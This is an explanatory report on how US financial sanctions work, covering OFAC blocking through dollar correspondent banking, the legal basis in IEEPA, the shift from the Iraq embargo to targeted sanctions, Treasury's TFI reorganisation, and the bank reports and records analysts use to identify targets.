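# The US Treasury's sanctions bureaucracy and what it takes to enforce agreements through finance

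## How a US financial sanction works

A financial sanction is a government order that forbids people and firms to move a target's money or do business with the target. In the United States, most such orders come from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs more than three dozen sanctions programmes, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Seward & Kissel. Some targets are whole countries, and others are individual people, companies or ships, among them terrorists, drug traffickers and suppliers of weapons programmes. OFAC's main public list of targets is the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN List. Every "US person" must freeze any property of a listed party that they hold, and may not deal with that party. "US person" covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside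 the country, and American companies, including their foreign branches.

By itself, a US sanction would bind mostly Americans. It reaches much further because companies all over the world pay each other in dollars, and a dollar payment between two foreigners usually passes through a bank in the United States. That bank must obey OFAC, so it may have to stop a payment between people who have never been to the country. Any other state or treaty body that wanted to enforce an AI agreement this way would need a similar position in world payments, or the help of a government that has one.

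### One payment through New York

Suppose a trading company in Dubai owes $2 million to a shipping company in Istanbul. Neither firm does business in America, but their banks each keep a dollar account at a large bank in New York. An account that one bank holds at another to make payments in the second bank's country or currency is called a correspondent account.

The Dubai bank sends New York a payment message, probably over SWIFT, the main messaging network between banks in different countries. SWIFT carries the instruction but does not clear or settle the payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Financial Messaging Systems*. The money moves when the New York bank subtracts $2 million from one correspondent account and adds it to the other. If the two foreign banks use different American banks, those two settle through their accounts at the Federal Reserve,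 and both have to check the payment. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contrast financial sanctions with sanctions on goods, which control whether the goods may cross a border. Funds flow through networks of banks, so payments are checked at the banks that record them on their ledgers.

The New York bank may know little about the deal beyond what the message contains. Training slides from Federal Reserve Financial Services (2017) show that an international wire has fields for the originator, the beneficiary's bank and the beneficiary, with names, addresses and account numbers. Software compares these details with OFAC's lists. The bank should run this check before it executes the transfer, according to the FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, the sanctions chapter of the manual US bank examiners use.

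Suppose the Istanbul shipping company is on the SDN List and the software flags its name. Bank staff hold the payment while they check whether this is the listed company or one with a similar name. If it is the listed company, the bank may not send the money back on its own authority, because once it has received the order, it needs OFAC's authorisation to cancel or amend it. It takes the $2 million from the Dubai bank's account and, instead of crediting the Istanbul bank, puts the money into a separate interest-bearing account in the United States. Money may leave that account only with OFAC's authorisation.

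OFAC distinguishes blocking property from seizing it, because the owner of blocked property keeps title. The title is of little use while the property is blocked, since nobody may transfer, withdraw or otherwise deal in the property without OFAC's permission.

The bank has ten business days to report what it did. Its report must include copies of the relevant papers, such as the payment instruction, the invoice or the bill of lading, according to OFAC's *If I reject a transaction or block property*. OFAC can therefore learn something about who trades with the target from each blocked payment. Every September, the bank reports again on any of the money it still holds.

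The Dubai company is not on any list, but it cannot access its $2 million and still owes the debt. The money stays frozen until OFAC takes the shipping company off the list, the government ends the programme, or someone obtains a licence, which is OFAC's permission for an otherwise prohibited transaction. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, with no application, while a specific licence covers only the applicants it names. A listing gets much of its force from this risk to third parties, who have good reason to check the list before they pay.

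A bank rejects a payment instead of blocking it when the law forbids the activity or the destination but no blocked person has an interest in the money. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) gives dealings with North Korea as an example. The National Law Review, citing OFAC's guidance, explains that the bank declines to process a rejected payment and returns it to the originator. The bank must also report the rejection within ten business days. If the match turns out to be false, or a licence or exemption covers the transaction, the bank may process the payment.

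### From an Act of Congress to a listed name

Most of OFAC's programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), though the Cuba programme rests on the older Trading with the Enemy Act. To use IEEPA, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes mainly from abroad, and must declare a national emergency over it. The President may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property.

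The President imposes sanctions by executive order. These orders typically set criteria, authorise the Treasury Secretary to designate whoever meets them, and block those people's property within US jurisdiction, as OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* describes. Designation is the legal act of naming a target. The criteria can concern conduct or status, such as a post in a certain government or a close family tie to a blocked person. Most programmes also let OFAC designate anyone a blocked person owns or controls, anyone who acts for that person, and anyone who gives material support.

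OFAC issues regulations for each programme, with the definitions, exemptions and general licences that a bank's lawyers will need. It then adds a name to the sanctions list when an official decides that the evidence fits the criteria. This requires no vote in Congress and no new order from the President.

In 2025 President Trump used the same Act, IEEPA, for the first time to impose tariffs, which covered imports from all trading partners. Several small businesses and twelve states sued. Their case also mattered for sanctions, because the government was relying on the same sentence of the Act that authorises blocking. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

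The reasoning left the President's power to impose sanctions intact, because the majority treated blocking and prohibition as normal uses of the Act and contrasted tariffs with them. All six justices in the majority joined the passage on the Act's wording. They read its nine verbs ("block", "regulate", "prohibit" and so on) as distinct actions that a President might take in sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. Their examples were ordinary sanctions: a ban on diamonds from an insurgent regime in Sierra Leone, and a 1995 order against dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Tariffs fell outside the Act because they raise revenue, which is a power of Congress.

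Still, the Court was not asked to rule on sanctions, and it declined to define the limits of the power to "regulate" imports. Three of the six (Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett) also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court looks for clear words from Congress before it finds a vast power in a statute. They refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine, and Chief Justice Roberts remarked that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis. A future litigant could try that argument against an unusually sweeping sanction, but would probably find it harder to win than the tariff case, because the statute includes the words "block" and "prohibit" but not "tariff". A measure designed to raise money would be much more vulnerable to the challenge.

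### What the law forbids, and to whom

Sanctions terms are confusing because they classify sanctions in two ways. "Blocking", "embargo" and "sectoral" describe what a sanction forbids, while "primary" and "secondary" describe whose conduct it is meant to govern.

Blocking is the strictest measure against a single target. Without a licence, even paying for the upkeep of a blocked house can be a crime. According to Chambers, US prosecutors in 2023 charged an associate of the Russian oligarch Viktor Vekselberg with conspiring to make prohibited payments to maintain four properties and to try to sell two of them.

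An embargo restricts business with a place, whoever the counterparty is. US persons may do almost no business with Cuba, for example. OFAC applies similarly broad prohibitions to Iran, North Korea, Crimea, and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics in Ukraine. Russia as a whole is not under an embargo, although OFAC forbids many categories of trade with it.

Sectoral sanctions are narrower, forbidding particular kinds of dealing with firms in one part of an economy. OFAC keeps a separate Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List for such firms in Russia. A US bank might be allowed to process an everyday payment for a company on this list but not to make it a new long-term loan. Foreign banks also have more latitude. Under guidance from OFAC (2018), a transaction with a firm on the sectoral list can count as "significant", and so put a foreign bank at risk, only if it involves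 deceptive practices and meets other conditions.

Primary sanctions bind US persons and transactions with a US connection. Cordoba Music Group settled with OFAC in December 2024 after shipping musical instruments and parts that it knew were going to Iran. Foreigners can also break primary sanctions by causing a US person to commit a violation, commonly through a dollar payment. This rule covers conduct like that of the Dubai company in the example, which asked a New York bank to serve a blocked person.

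Secondary sanctions target foreigners and need no US connection. In 2026 OFAC issued an alert about China's "teapots", small independent oil refineries, many of them in Shandong province, that buy Iranian crude. It said it was prepared to use secondary sanctions against foreign banks that keep supporting the trade, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). A Chinese bank that lends to such a refinery in yuan, with no American involved, breaks no primary sanction, but it risks losing its correspondent accounts in the United States or being put on the SDN List. The Iranian case may change, because a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed in June 2026 includes an end to US sanctions, though in August Chambers was unsure that it would hold. The line between primary and secondary sanctions is also not sharp, since most programmes already allow OFAC to designate a foreigner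 for "material support", whether or not they explicitly threaten secondary sanctions.

### Who does what in Washington

OFAC belongs to Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI), which dates from 2004 and has over 1,000 employees, according to the U.S. Treasury. TFI also contains the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA), Treasury's own intelligence agency, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the main anti-money-laundering law and analyses the suspicious activity reports that banks file. The State Department advises on foreign policy and makes some designations itself, such as that of Cuba's Ministry of Construction in August 2026, which is mentioned in OFAC's *Featured FAQs*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods and technology. OFAC handles sanctions violations as civil matters,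 while the Justice Department prosecutes wilful ones as crimes. The Justice Department can also go to court to have assets forfeited, which means the owner loses them permanently.

### Why banks do most of the execution

Ordinary payments go through banks rather than these agencies, and the law gives banks a strong reason to check them. It forbids banks to process a payment of any size for a target. OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, which means that a bank may have to pay even if it had no reason to know that it was breaking the rules. *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, one of OFAC's answers to banks, makes clear that the law does not require them to use screening software or scan anything. Banks have to work out for themselves how to avoid violations, and they pay for the software and the staff.

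The state still has to produce names and rules that banks can act on. Each name needs enough detail for a clerk to tell the target from others with the same name. FFIEC examiners treat a high volume of false matches as a sign that a bank's screening may need review, and they warn that the SDN List may not include every variant of a target's name. The rules have to specify whether the clerk should block, reject or process a transaction. The list also has no force unless banks believe that a breach will have consequences for them.

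Banks are much worse at stopping payments to blocked companies that are not on OFAC's list. A company is blocked, listed or not, if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it. But OFAC (2015) does not expect a bank to research unlisted parties if the bank is purely an intermediary, has no direct relationship with the company and has no reason to know who owns it. OFAC would not pursue such a bank for letting the payment through. If the Istanbul shipping company had been an unlisted subsidiary of a listed one, it would probably have received its $2 million.

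Some money still gets through despite sanctions. A Treasury investigation found that the UAE branch of Egypt's Banque Misr had handled $1.8 billion for Iranian shadow networks, according to Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*, which takes the figure from a newspaper report. The article attributes the problem to long payment chains, which make suspicious activity hard for US banks to identify. Sanctioning a bank can lengthen these chains. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, a study of correspondent relationships, found that sanctions imposed between 2021 and 2025 cut targeted banks' links to the major currencies, but that those banks often kept some access through longer, indirect and more fragile routes. With each extra bank on a route, the target's name is more likely to drop out of the payment message before it reaches New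 York.

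## Moving from embargoes to targeted sanctions and creating an office to run them

An embargo on a whole country takes much less government work than targeted sanctions do. Customs officers and banks need only check whether a cargo or payment is bound for that country, and most of the remaining official work is deciding what to exempt. Targeted sanctions leave most trade alone, so banks can stop payments to targets only if a government has named them. To do that, officials must find out who is behind the objectionable conduct, what those people own, and whether they have moved it into someone else's name.

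The UN imposed an embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The embargo's effects, and what people believed about them, pushed governments towards sanctioning specific individuals. In 2004, the US Treasury created an office focused on that task.

### The embargo on Iraq

Within four days of the invasion, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 661* (1990) required every state to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to stop sending funds to the Iraqi government or to businesses in either country. The resolution exempted medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. It also created a committee of all Council members, which *Resolution 666* (1990) made responsible for determining whether such circumstances had arisen. Iraq imported roughly 70 percent of its food, according to Dyson and Cetorelli's *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*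 (2017), and its government quickly began rationing.

A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991, but the embargo stayed. The Council now required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction before the embargo could end, and inspections went more slowly than expected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. Without oil revenue, Iraq could not import enough food and medicine, and living conditions deteriorated sharply between 1991 and 1995. The Council had offered in 1991 to let Iraq export $1.6 billion of oil every six months to pay for relief, but Iraq refused the terms.

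In April 1995 the Council tried again with the oil-for-food programme. Iraq could sell a limited amount of oil, at first $2 billion worth every six months, and the proceeds went into an account under UN control. Negotiations with the Iraqi government lasted until May 1996, and the first food arrived in March 1997, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which ran the scheme. In the programme's later years, 59 percent of the oil revenue paid for relief in the centre and south and 13 percent for relief in the Kurdish north. Another 25 percent went to war reparations, and the rest covered UN costs and weapons inspections. By the office's count, Iraq had received about $13 billion in food and over $2 billion in medicines and health supplies by March 2003.

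Administering these exemptions involved the sanctions committee deeply in Iraq's economy. *The Enduring Lessons of the Iraq Sanctions* (2020), from the Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP), describes a 2001 rule intended to stop corruption in oil sales. Buyers had to sign contracts without knowing the price, which the committee would set the following month. In MERIP's judgement, the rule made the purchases commercially unfeasible, and it would have reduced the income meant to pay for food.

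### The dispute over child deaths

In 1995 researchers working under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed households in Baghdad, using field staff from the Iraqi government. They reported that 245 of every 1,000 children were dying before the age of five, compared with 33 before the sanctions, and estimated that the sanctions had caused 567,000 child deaths. Newspapers and television reported the figure. In the best-known exchange, in 1996, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, about reports that half a million children had died, and Albright answered that "we think the price is worth it" (quoted in Herring 2010, a review of *Invisible War*, a book on the embargo).

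A correction had already cast doubt on the figure by then, but few people noticed it. In 1996 and 1997 interviewers went back to the same mothers, this time with international supervisors, and could not confirm many of the deaths. Some had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

Unicef then ran a much larger survey in 1999. It did the work itself in the Kurdish north, but the Iraqi government supplied the interviewers for the 24,000 households covered in the centre and south. According to the survey, child mortality there rose from 59 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. Unicef's head said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. An independent panel checked the survey's procedures and data and found nothing wrong.

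Researchers could test these results only after the 2003 invasion. Surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011 took full birth histories from women in 21,000, 18,000 and 36,000 households, which allowed demographers to reconstruct death rates for the 1990s. None shows the jump, and all put child mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, less than a third of the 1999 survey's figure. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Iraqi officials rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted. The UN revised its mortality estimates in 2009, raising its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70.

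The case for fraud is strong but indirect. Dyson and Cetorelli do not know whether the data were falsified during the interviews or when staff entered them, and Unicef had not released the data when they wrote. Later surveys could have missed some deaths, since women may leave out children who died long ago. This worried the organisers of the 2004 survey so much that they sent interviewers back to every household, and the rate still came out low. It seems unlikely that three separate surveys all missed most of the deaths.

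Earlier estimates of the toll varied widely. One group of demographers put the deaths from war and sanctions between 1991 and 1998 at 380,000 to 480,000, while another counted no more than 68,000 for 1991 to 1996, according to *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*. Given the later surveys, the half-million figure and the claim that the embargo doubled child mortality are no longer credible. The correction also removes an argument for the war. Tony Blair told Britain's Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40 because the invasion had removed Saddam Hussein, but the figure of 130 came from the false data.

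But the embargo may still have killed people, even though mortality did not spike. Death rates were falling in neighbouring countries, and sanctions may have kept Iraq's from falling too. It is hard to tell how much sanctions were to blame, because Iraq's progress in reducing mortality had slowed in the early 1980s and did not recover after the sanctions ended. Bombing had also wrecked water and sewage systems in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli think the sanctions were a very small part of the harm Iraq suffered under Saddam, but they do not doubt that the embargo greatly reduced imports of food and medicine.

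The economic figures need similar care. Iraq's national income per head fell from around $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000). Health funds fell 90 percent during the 1990s, according to an Iraqi health ministry analysis cited in *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*. However, the same paper reports that real income per head had already fallen 57 percent during the war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988.

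One can reject the mortality figures and still oppose this kind of embargo. The economist Michael Spagat, who calls the reported spike in mortality a myth, said in an exchange on ZNetwork that he did not think the sanctions were a good idea and would not recommend them in a similar case. Ordinary Iraqis had little say over their government's weapons, and the government got better at evading the embargo over time. UN bodies also depended on Iraqi government employees to measure the harm, so the government could influence the debate over whether to continue the embargo.

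### Designing sanctions against named people

Diplomats began work on an alternative while the high figures were still widely believed, but they also had complaints that did not depend on those figures. At the UN Security Council's *4394th meeting* (2001), the Swedish official Hans Dahlgren said that too many sanctions had hurt vulnerable groups and done little to change the target's behaviour. He recalled seeing, at the border between Sierra Leone and Guinea, that anyone could break the oil embargo by taking another road through the jungle. Ibrahima Fall, a UN assistant secretary-general, spoke of the cost to neighbouring countries.

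Switzerland held the first expert seminars on targeted financial sanctions at Interlaken in 1998 and 1999. Government officials, central bankers, commercial bankers and academics discussed what an asset freeze would require in practice. They drafted standard wording for UN Security Council resolutions, so that countries would interpret a freeze the same way, and listed the powers a government needs in its own law. A bank also has to know who benefits from an account, since a target can put money in someone else's name.

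Germany's Bonn-Berlin process of 1999–2000 drafted similar texts for arms embargoes and travel bans. Sweden then started the Stockholm process, in which 123 people from 35 countries studied how to implement targeted sanctions. The resulting report, *Making Targeted Sanctions Effective* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2003), described a chain of implementation that runs from the Security Council through national governments to the people around the target, and in which weakness at any point limits the whole effort. Travel bans were relatively easy to implement and financial sanctions were harder, while governments rarely implemented arms embargoes effectively. Many states lacked the trained staff or the laws to implement sanctions.

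The UN was also short of staff, and the Secretariat had no department for sanctions like the one it had for peacekeeping. Fall told the Council that the Secretariat urgently needed experts in international finance, customs and arms trafficking, among other fields. The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, complained that separate panels of experts kept investigating the same networks. The arms trafficker Victor Bout appeared in every panel's report, and some investigators had changed their travel plans to avoid arriving just after colleagues from another panel. France wanted a single permanent monitoring body. A month later, *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* (Cortright, Lopez and Gerber 2001) credited the Council with better-designed sanctions but found that rivalry among its permanent members, poor compliance and a lack of monitoring capacity were undermining them.

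Without this staff work, a name on a sanctions list can be of little use. Sue Eckert, who worked on the Interlaken manual, told Canadian parliamentarians that one early UN entry gave only a country and the name "Big Freddy", according to openparliament.ca. A bank could hardly have screened for him with so little information. The UN now publishes passport details and dates of birth where it has them. Eckert also described an idea from that period called "freeze and release", in which governments would freeze a wide range of assets at once and sort out the details later. This would give targets less time to move their money, but it would also cut people off from their assets before anyone had properly investigated them.

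### The first American terrorist lists

The United States had started naming private groups and individuals before these seminars began. OFAC's older lists had mostly covered people and front companies that acted for embargoed governments. On 23 January 1995 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12947, which blocked the property of terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process. The first list under the order had 18 people and 12 organisations, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Israeli extremist groups Kach and Kahane Chai. Clinton expanded the list with another order in August 1998, and by the end of that year it included Osama bin Laden.

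The 1995 order was tied to one region's peace process. President Bush's Executive Order 13224, signed on 23 September 2001, applied to terrorism anywhere and let officials designate people who gave terrorists money, services or other support. Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to freeze terrorist assets.

The new order made it legally easy to list a donor, a charity or a money changer, but somebody still had to show what they had done. Such targets may never have carried a weapon, and the evidence against them may be a pattern of payments. Treasury had only a small intelligence support office, dating from 1977, and the department was about to lose most of its investigators.

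### How Treasury put the pieces together

In 2003 the government moved the Secret Service and the Customs Service from Treasury to the new Department of Homeland Security, and the law-enforcement side of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms to the Justice Department. Treasury kept OFAC, FinCEN and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service. On 31 March 2003 it created an Executive Office for Terrorist Financing and Financial Crimes to take charge of enforcement policy.

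Congress wanted something larger, and in December 2003 it created the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA) through the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2004. The leaders of the Senate Banking Committee also exchanged letters with Treasury Secretary John Snow that month about a new structure. Treasury announced the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI) on 8 March 2004. Two days later President Bush said he would nominate Stuart Levey, a senior Justice Department official, to lead it.

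On 28 April, Snow signed Treasury Order 105-17, *Establishment of the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence* (US Treasury Department, 2004). The order abolished the previous year's arrangement and put five existing or planned offices under one under secretary, who reported to the Secretary through the Deputy Secretary.

| Part of TFI | Its work | Reported in April 2004 to |
|---|---|---|
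| Office of Terrorist Financing | Policy, and relations with foreign governments and banks | Assistant Secretary for Terrorist Financing |
| OIA | Intelligence analysis | Assistant Secretary for Intelligence and Analysis |
| OFAC | Sanctions | Under Secretary |
| FinCEN | Bank reports and anti-money-laundering rules | Under Secretary |
| Executive Office for Asset Forfeiture | Management of forfeited assets | Under Secretary |

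TFI started small. Deputy Secretary Samuel Bodman told the Senate Banking Committee on 29 April that Treasury could spend up to $2 million to start TFI that fiscal year and hire up to 15 people, according to USINFO's *Treasury Unit to Consolidate Anti-Terrorist Financing Functions* (2004). Levey took office in July. In December Congress wrote TFI into law and placed OIA inside it, so that a later Secretary could not cancel the structure with another order.

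### What one under secretary could do

Before the reorganisation, a CIA analyst might have known that a charity was paying for bombings but had no power to freeze its account. OFAC had that power but depended on what other agencies chose to share. Once both jobs came under Levey, OIA could ask the intelligence agencies for the specific facts a designation still lacked. OFAC could check the evidence against the legal criteria while FinCEN searched the banks' reports. The policy staff could then consider whether a quiet request to a foreign government might work better than a public listing.

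Janice Gardner, then head of OIA, told senators in 2006 that Levey led weekly targeting meetings with officials from OIA, OFAC and FinCEN. Treasury had also built a top-secret network for about 30 users, and by 2008 it had around 130. The meetings and the network's growth show that the offices were working together, but not that they chose better targets than before.

The reorganisation also created rivalries. Bodman assured the Senate that TFI would not duplicate the work of the Justice Department, Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies, all of which were also pursuing terrorist money. He planned to staff OIA partly by drawing on OFAC and FinCEN, which needed their own analysts. From the start, OIA had to support the hunt for terrorist finance and brief senior Treasury officials on the whole world economy.

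The 2004 order let the under secretary delegate supervision of OFAC and FinCEN to the assistant secretary for terrorist financing, which would have put the policy office above both of them. The US Code's *Terrorism and financial intelligence* now prevents this by requiring OFAC to report directly to the under secretary and barring the under secretary from delegating authority over FinCEN. Treasury must also notify the banking committees in Congress within 72 hours of proposing to reorganise its work on money laundering and terrorist financing, and before the change takes effect.

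That rule helps Congress protect the structure but gives it no information about individual cases. Inside TFI, the official who wants a designation supervises both the analysts who supply the evidence and the office that makes the decision. An analyst with doubts has to raise them with people who may already have promised the White House a result. Treasury's published performance measure for OIA is the share of customers satisfied with its products, which was 74 percent in 2022. Customer satisfaction is some evidence that the analysis is useful, but customers may be equally pleased with analysis that supports a weak case. Outside oversight could also come late. Treasury began tracking international bank messages after the 2001 attacks, and the federal privacy board received a briefing on the program in November 2006, five months after newspapers revealed it.

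### Which harms targeting reduced and which it moved

Sanctioning individuals spares most of a population the direct effect of a ban. If OFAC lists a general, importers in his country can still buy wheat without a committee's approval, and its neighbours can keep trading with it. Mistakes are also easier to undo, at least in principle, because OFAC can remove one name without changing its policy towards the country.

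Targeted sanctions place more of the burden on the people listed. Moiseienko notes in *Crime and Sanctions* that they can lose their assets, right to travel, reputation and access to banks by executive decision, which courts review only afterwards. Unlike the millions who suffer under an embargo, they are individually accused and may have to argue against evidence that the government keeps secret. People with similar names can also have their payments held up.

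Much of the work moved to companies, which must check customers against lists that governments do not always design with companies in mind. Fitzgerald, in *Smarter "Smart" Sanctions*, called targeted sanctions "still pretty dumb" and urged governments to give more thought to commercial practicality. Poorer governments must also train police, customs officers and bank supervisors to enforce decisions they had no part in making. Some banks avoid the trouble of checking customers by dropping whole groups of lawful ones, which bankers call de-risking. If a medical supplier loses its account this way, patients may go without supplies that no official decided to refuse, whereas the Iraq committee kept records of what it refused.

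Sanctions may still harm public health. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality* (2025) compares death rates across countries and finds that sanctions do about as much damage as armed conflict, with especially strong effects from unilateral, economic and American sanctions. These findings call for some caution because countries under sanctions are often in crisis for other reasons, and "economic sanctions" covers broad trade restrictions as well as asset freezes. But targeted sanctions can also hurt many people, depending on who is listed. Listing a general affects few households besides his own, whereas a central bank or a national oil company may handle most of the foreign currency that a country uses to buy food and medicine.

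## Gathering the financial intelligence that identifies targets

OFAC can list a general because his identity is public, but a man who buys missile parts through a trading company in somebody else's name is much harder to find. The evidence against him may be a few payments at different banks, a company registration abroad and a shipping document, and each may look innocent on its own. Treasury's analysts have to find these records and work out which ones concern the same people.

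### What banks report

Much of the intelligence comes from suspicious activity reports (SARs), confidential forms in which banks and other financial businesses tell FinCEN about transactions that may involve crime. A SAR identifies the parties and explains why the transaction looked suspicious. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. A bank must report suspected abuse by its own insiders whatever the amount. For other suspected violations, the threshold is $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the violation and on whether the bank can identify a suspect, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not.

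According to the law firm Orrick (2026), 59 percent of the reports of suspected human smuggling from money transmitters and similar businesses were filed partly because staff could not verify any relationship between sender and recipient. Banks noticed customers who seemed to be splitting up cash deposits, which can keep each one under the reporting threshold. Banks filed only about 3 percent of the smuggling reports, but theirs covered 61 percent of the money.

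FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, and the different start dates do not obviously explain the gap. Banks and credit unions filed just over half of the reports in the Forvis Mazars count.

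Roughly 13,000 new SARs arrive each day, so investigators mostly search them instead of reading them as they come in. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025, but 61.4 million came from federal agencies that have the data integrated into their own systems, so many were probably automated. FinCEN doesn't count how many reports people read closely, but its figures for five FBI programmes give some idea. The FBI's subjects appeared in about 20,000 of the year's SARs, or less than half of one percent. Other agencies also use the reports, and a SAR that nobody opens this year may be useful when a name comes up later.

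SARs seem more useful for adding to a case than for starting one. Of the investigations that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent had a primary subject who already appeared in FinCEN's data, but only 11.7 percent began with a filing. Investigators can also use the reports to gauge the rough size of a problem. FinCEN used them to identify about $9 billion in potential Iranian shadow-banking flows during 2024, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. That total is tentative because it depends on what banks found suspicious.

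### Asking for particular records

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an investigator who has a suspect's name can ask FinCEN to send it to thousands of financial institutions at once. The investigator needs credible evidence for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. A positive response shows where an account or transaction is, but the investigator then normally needs a subpoena to get the underlying records.

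OFAC can issue its own subpoenas without a judge's approval, requiring people and firms under US jurisdiction to produce records about transactions that its sanctions cover. A bank in Dubai with no American presence may ignore a subpoena, but the New York bank that holds its correspondent account will have records of its dollar payments. For other foreign records, FinCEN can ask its counterparts in the Egmont Group, a network of 182 national financial intelligence units. FinCEN sent them 539 requests in fiscal 2025, and they volunteered information 888 times.

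### Finding the owner of a company

Bank records often lead to a company, and the analyst then needs to identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to give Treasury a central database of these owners. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting, and on 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what US persons had already filed, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

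Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their non-American owners. But Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) points out that foreigners may be able to avoid this by forming an American company instead. This is a serious gap for sanctions investigators because a foreign target who wants access to American banks has good reason to form one. A later administration could restore the reporting duty for American companies because the statute remains in force, as Hunton's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* explains, but it would have to collect the deleted data again.

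Treasury defends the change as relief for millions of small businesses. When a company opens an account, its bank must still identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more and one person who manages it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Each bank keeps this information in its own files, so an investigator has to find the right bank first. The 25 percent threshold can also miss owners who count under OFAC's 50 percent rule, which adds up the shares of all blocked owners. If three blocked people each own 20 percent of a company, the company is blocked, but the bank need not identify any of them as an owner.

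FinCEN has also eased the banks' duty to collect beneficial owner information. Under an order of February 2026, banks need not collect it again each time an existing customer opens another account. On 17 November FinCEN proposed writing this relief into its regulations and letting banks get the information from third parties if the customer certifies it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the relief on the grounds that asking the same customer repeatedly has little value. That seems right for a company whose owners stay the same. Front companies can change hands, though, and identifying the new owners then depends largely on whether the bank notices the change.

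### Cargo, cryptocurrency and secret sources

Shipping and customs records help analysts check whether a payment was for the goods listed on the invoice. A bill of lading lists the sender, the recipient and the goods. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, so an analyst can compare a tanker's route with its papers. Crews can switch off the transmitter or send a false position, but satellite images may still show where the ship went. A gap in transmission proves little by itself, but a ship that stops transmitting near an Iranian oil terminal and reappears lower in the water has probably loaded there.

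Anyone can see most cryptocurrency transfers on a public blockchain, but the ledger lists addresses instead of names. Analysts group the addresses that seem to belong to the same owner. If one Bitcoin transaction spends money from five addresses, for example, the same person probably holds the keys to all five. Analysts then follow the money until it reaches an exchange that has checked its customers' identities, and subpoena the exchange. The grouping can be wrong when users combine their payments to hide who paid whom.

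OIA, Treasury's intelligence agency, adds classified material such as intercepted messages and reports from informants. This material can show what a person knew and intended, which financial records rarely do. But the government may be unable to reveal the best evidence without exposing its source.

### The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Treasury began ordering SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, to hand over payment messages for use against terrorism. SWIFT kept copies of the messages on servers in both Europe and the United States, so Treasury could use an order served in America to obtain records of payments between Europeans as well. In June 2006 *The New York Times* and other newspapers revealed the programme, setting off a long dispute in Europe over privacy.

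In January 2010 SWIFT split its system into a European zone and an American one, and Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep its terrorist finance tracking programme going. The European Parliament rejected the first version. It accepted a second in July 2010 after requiring a check by Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*.

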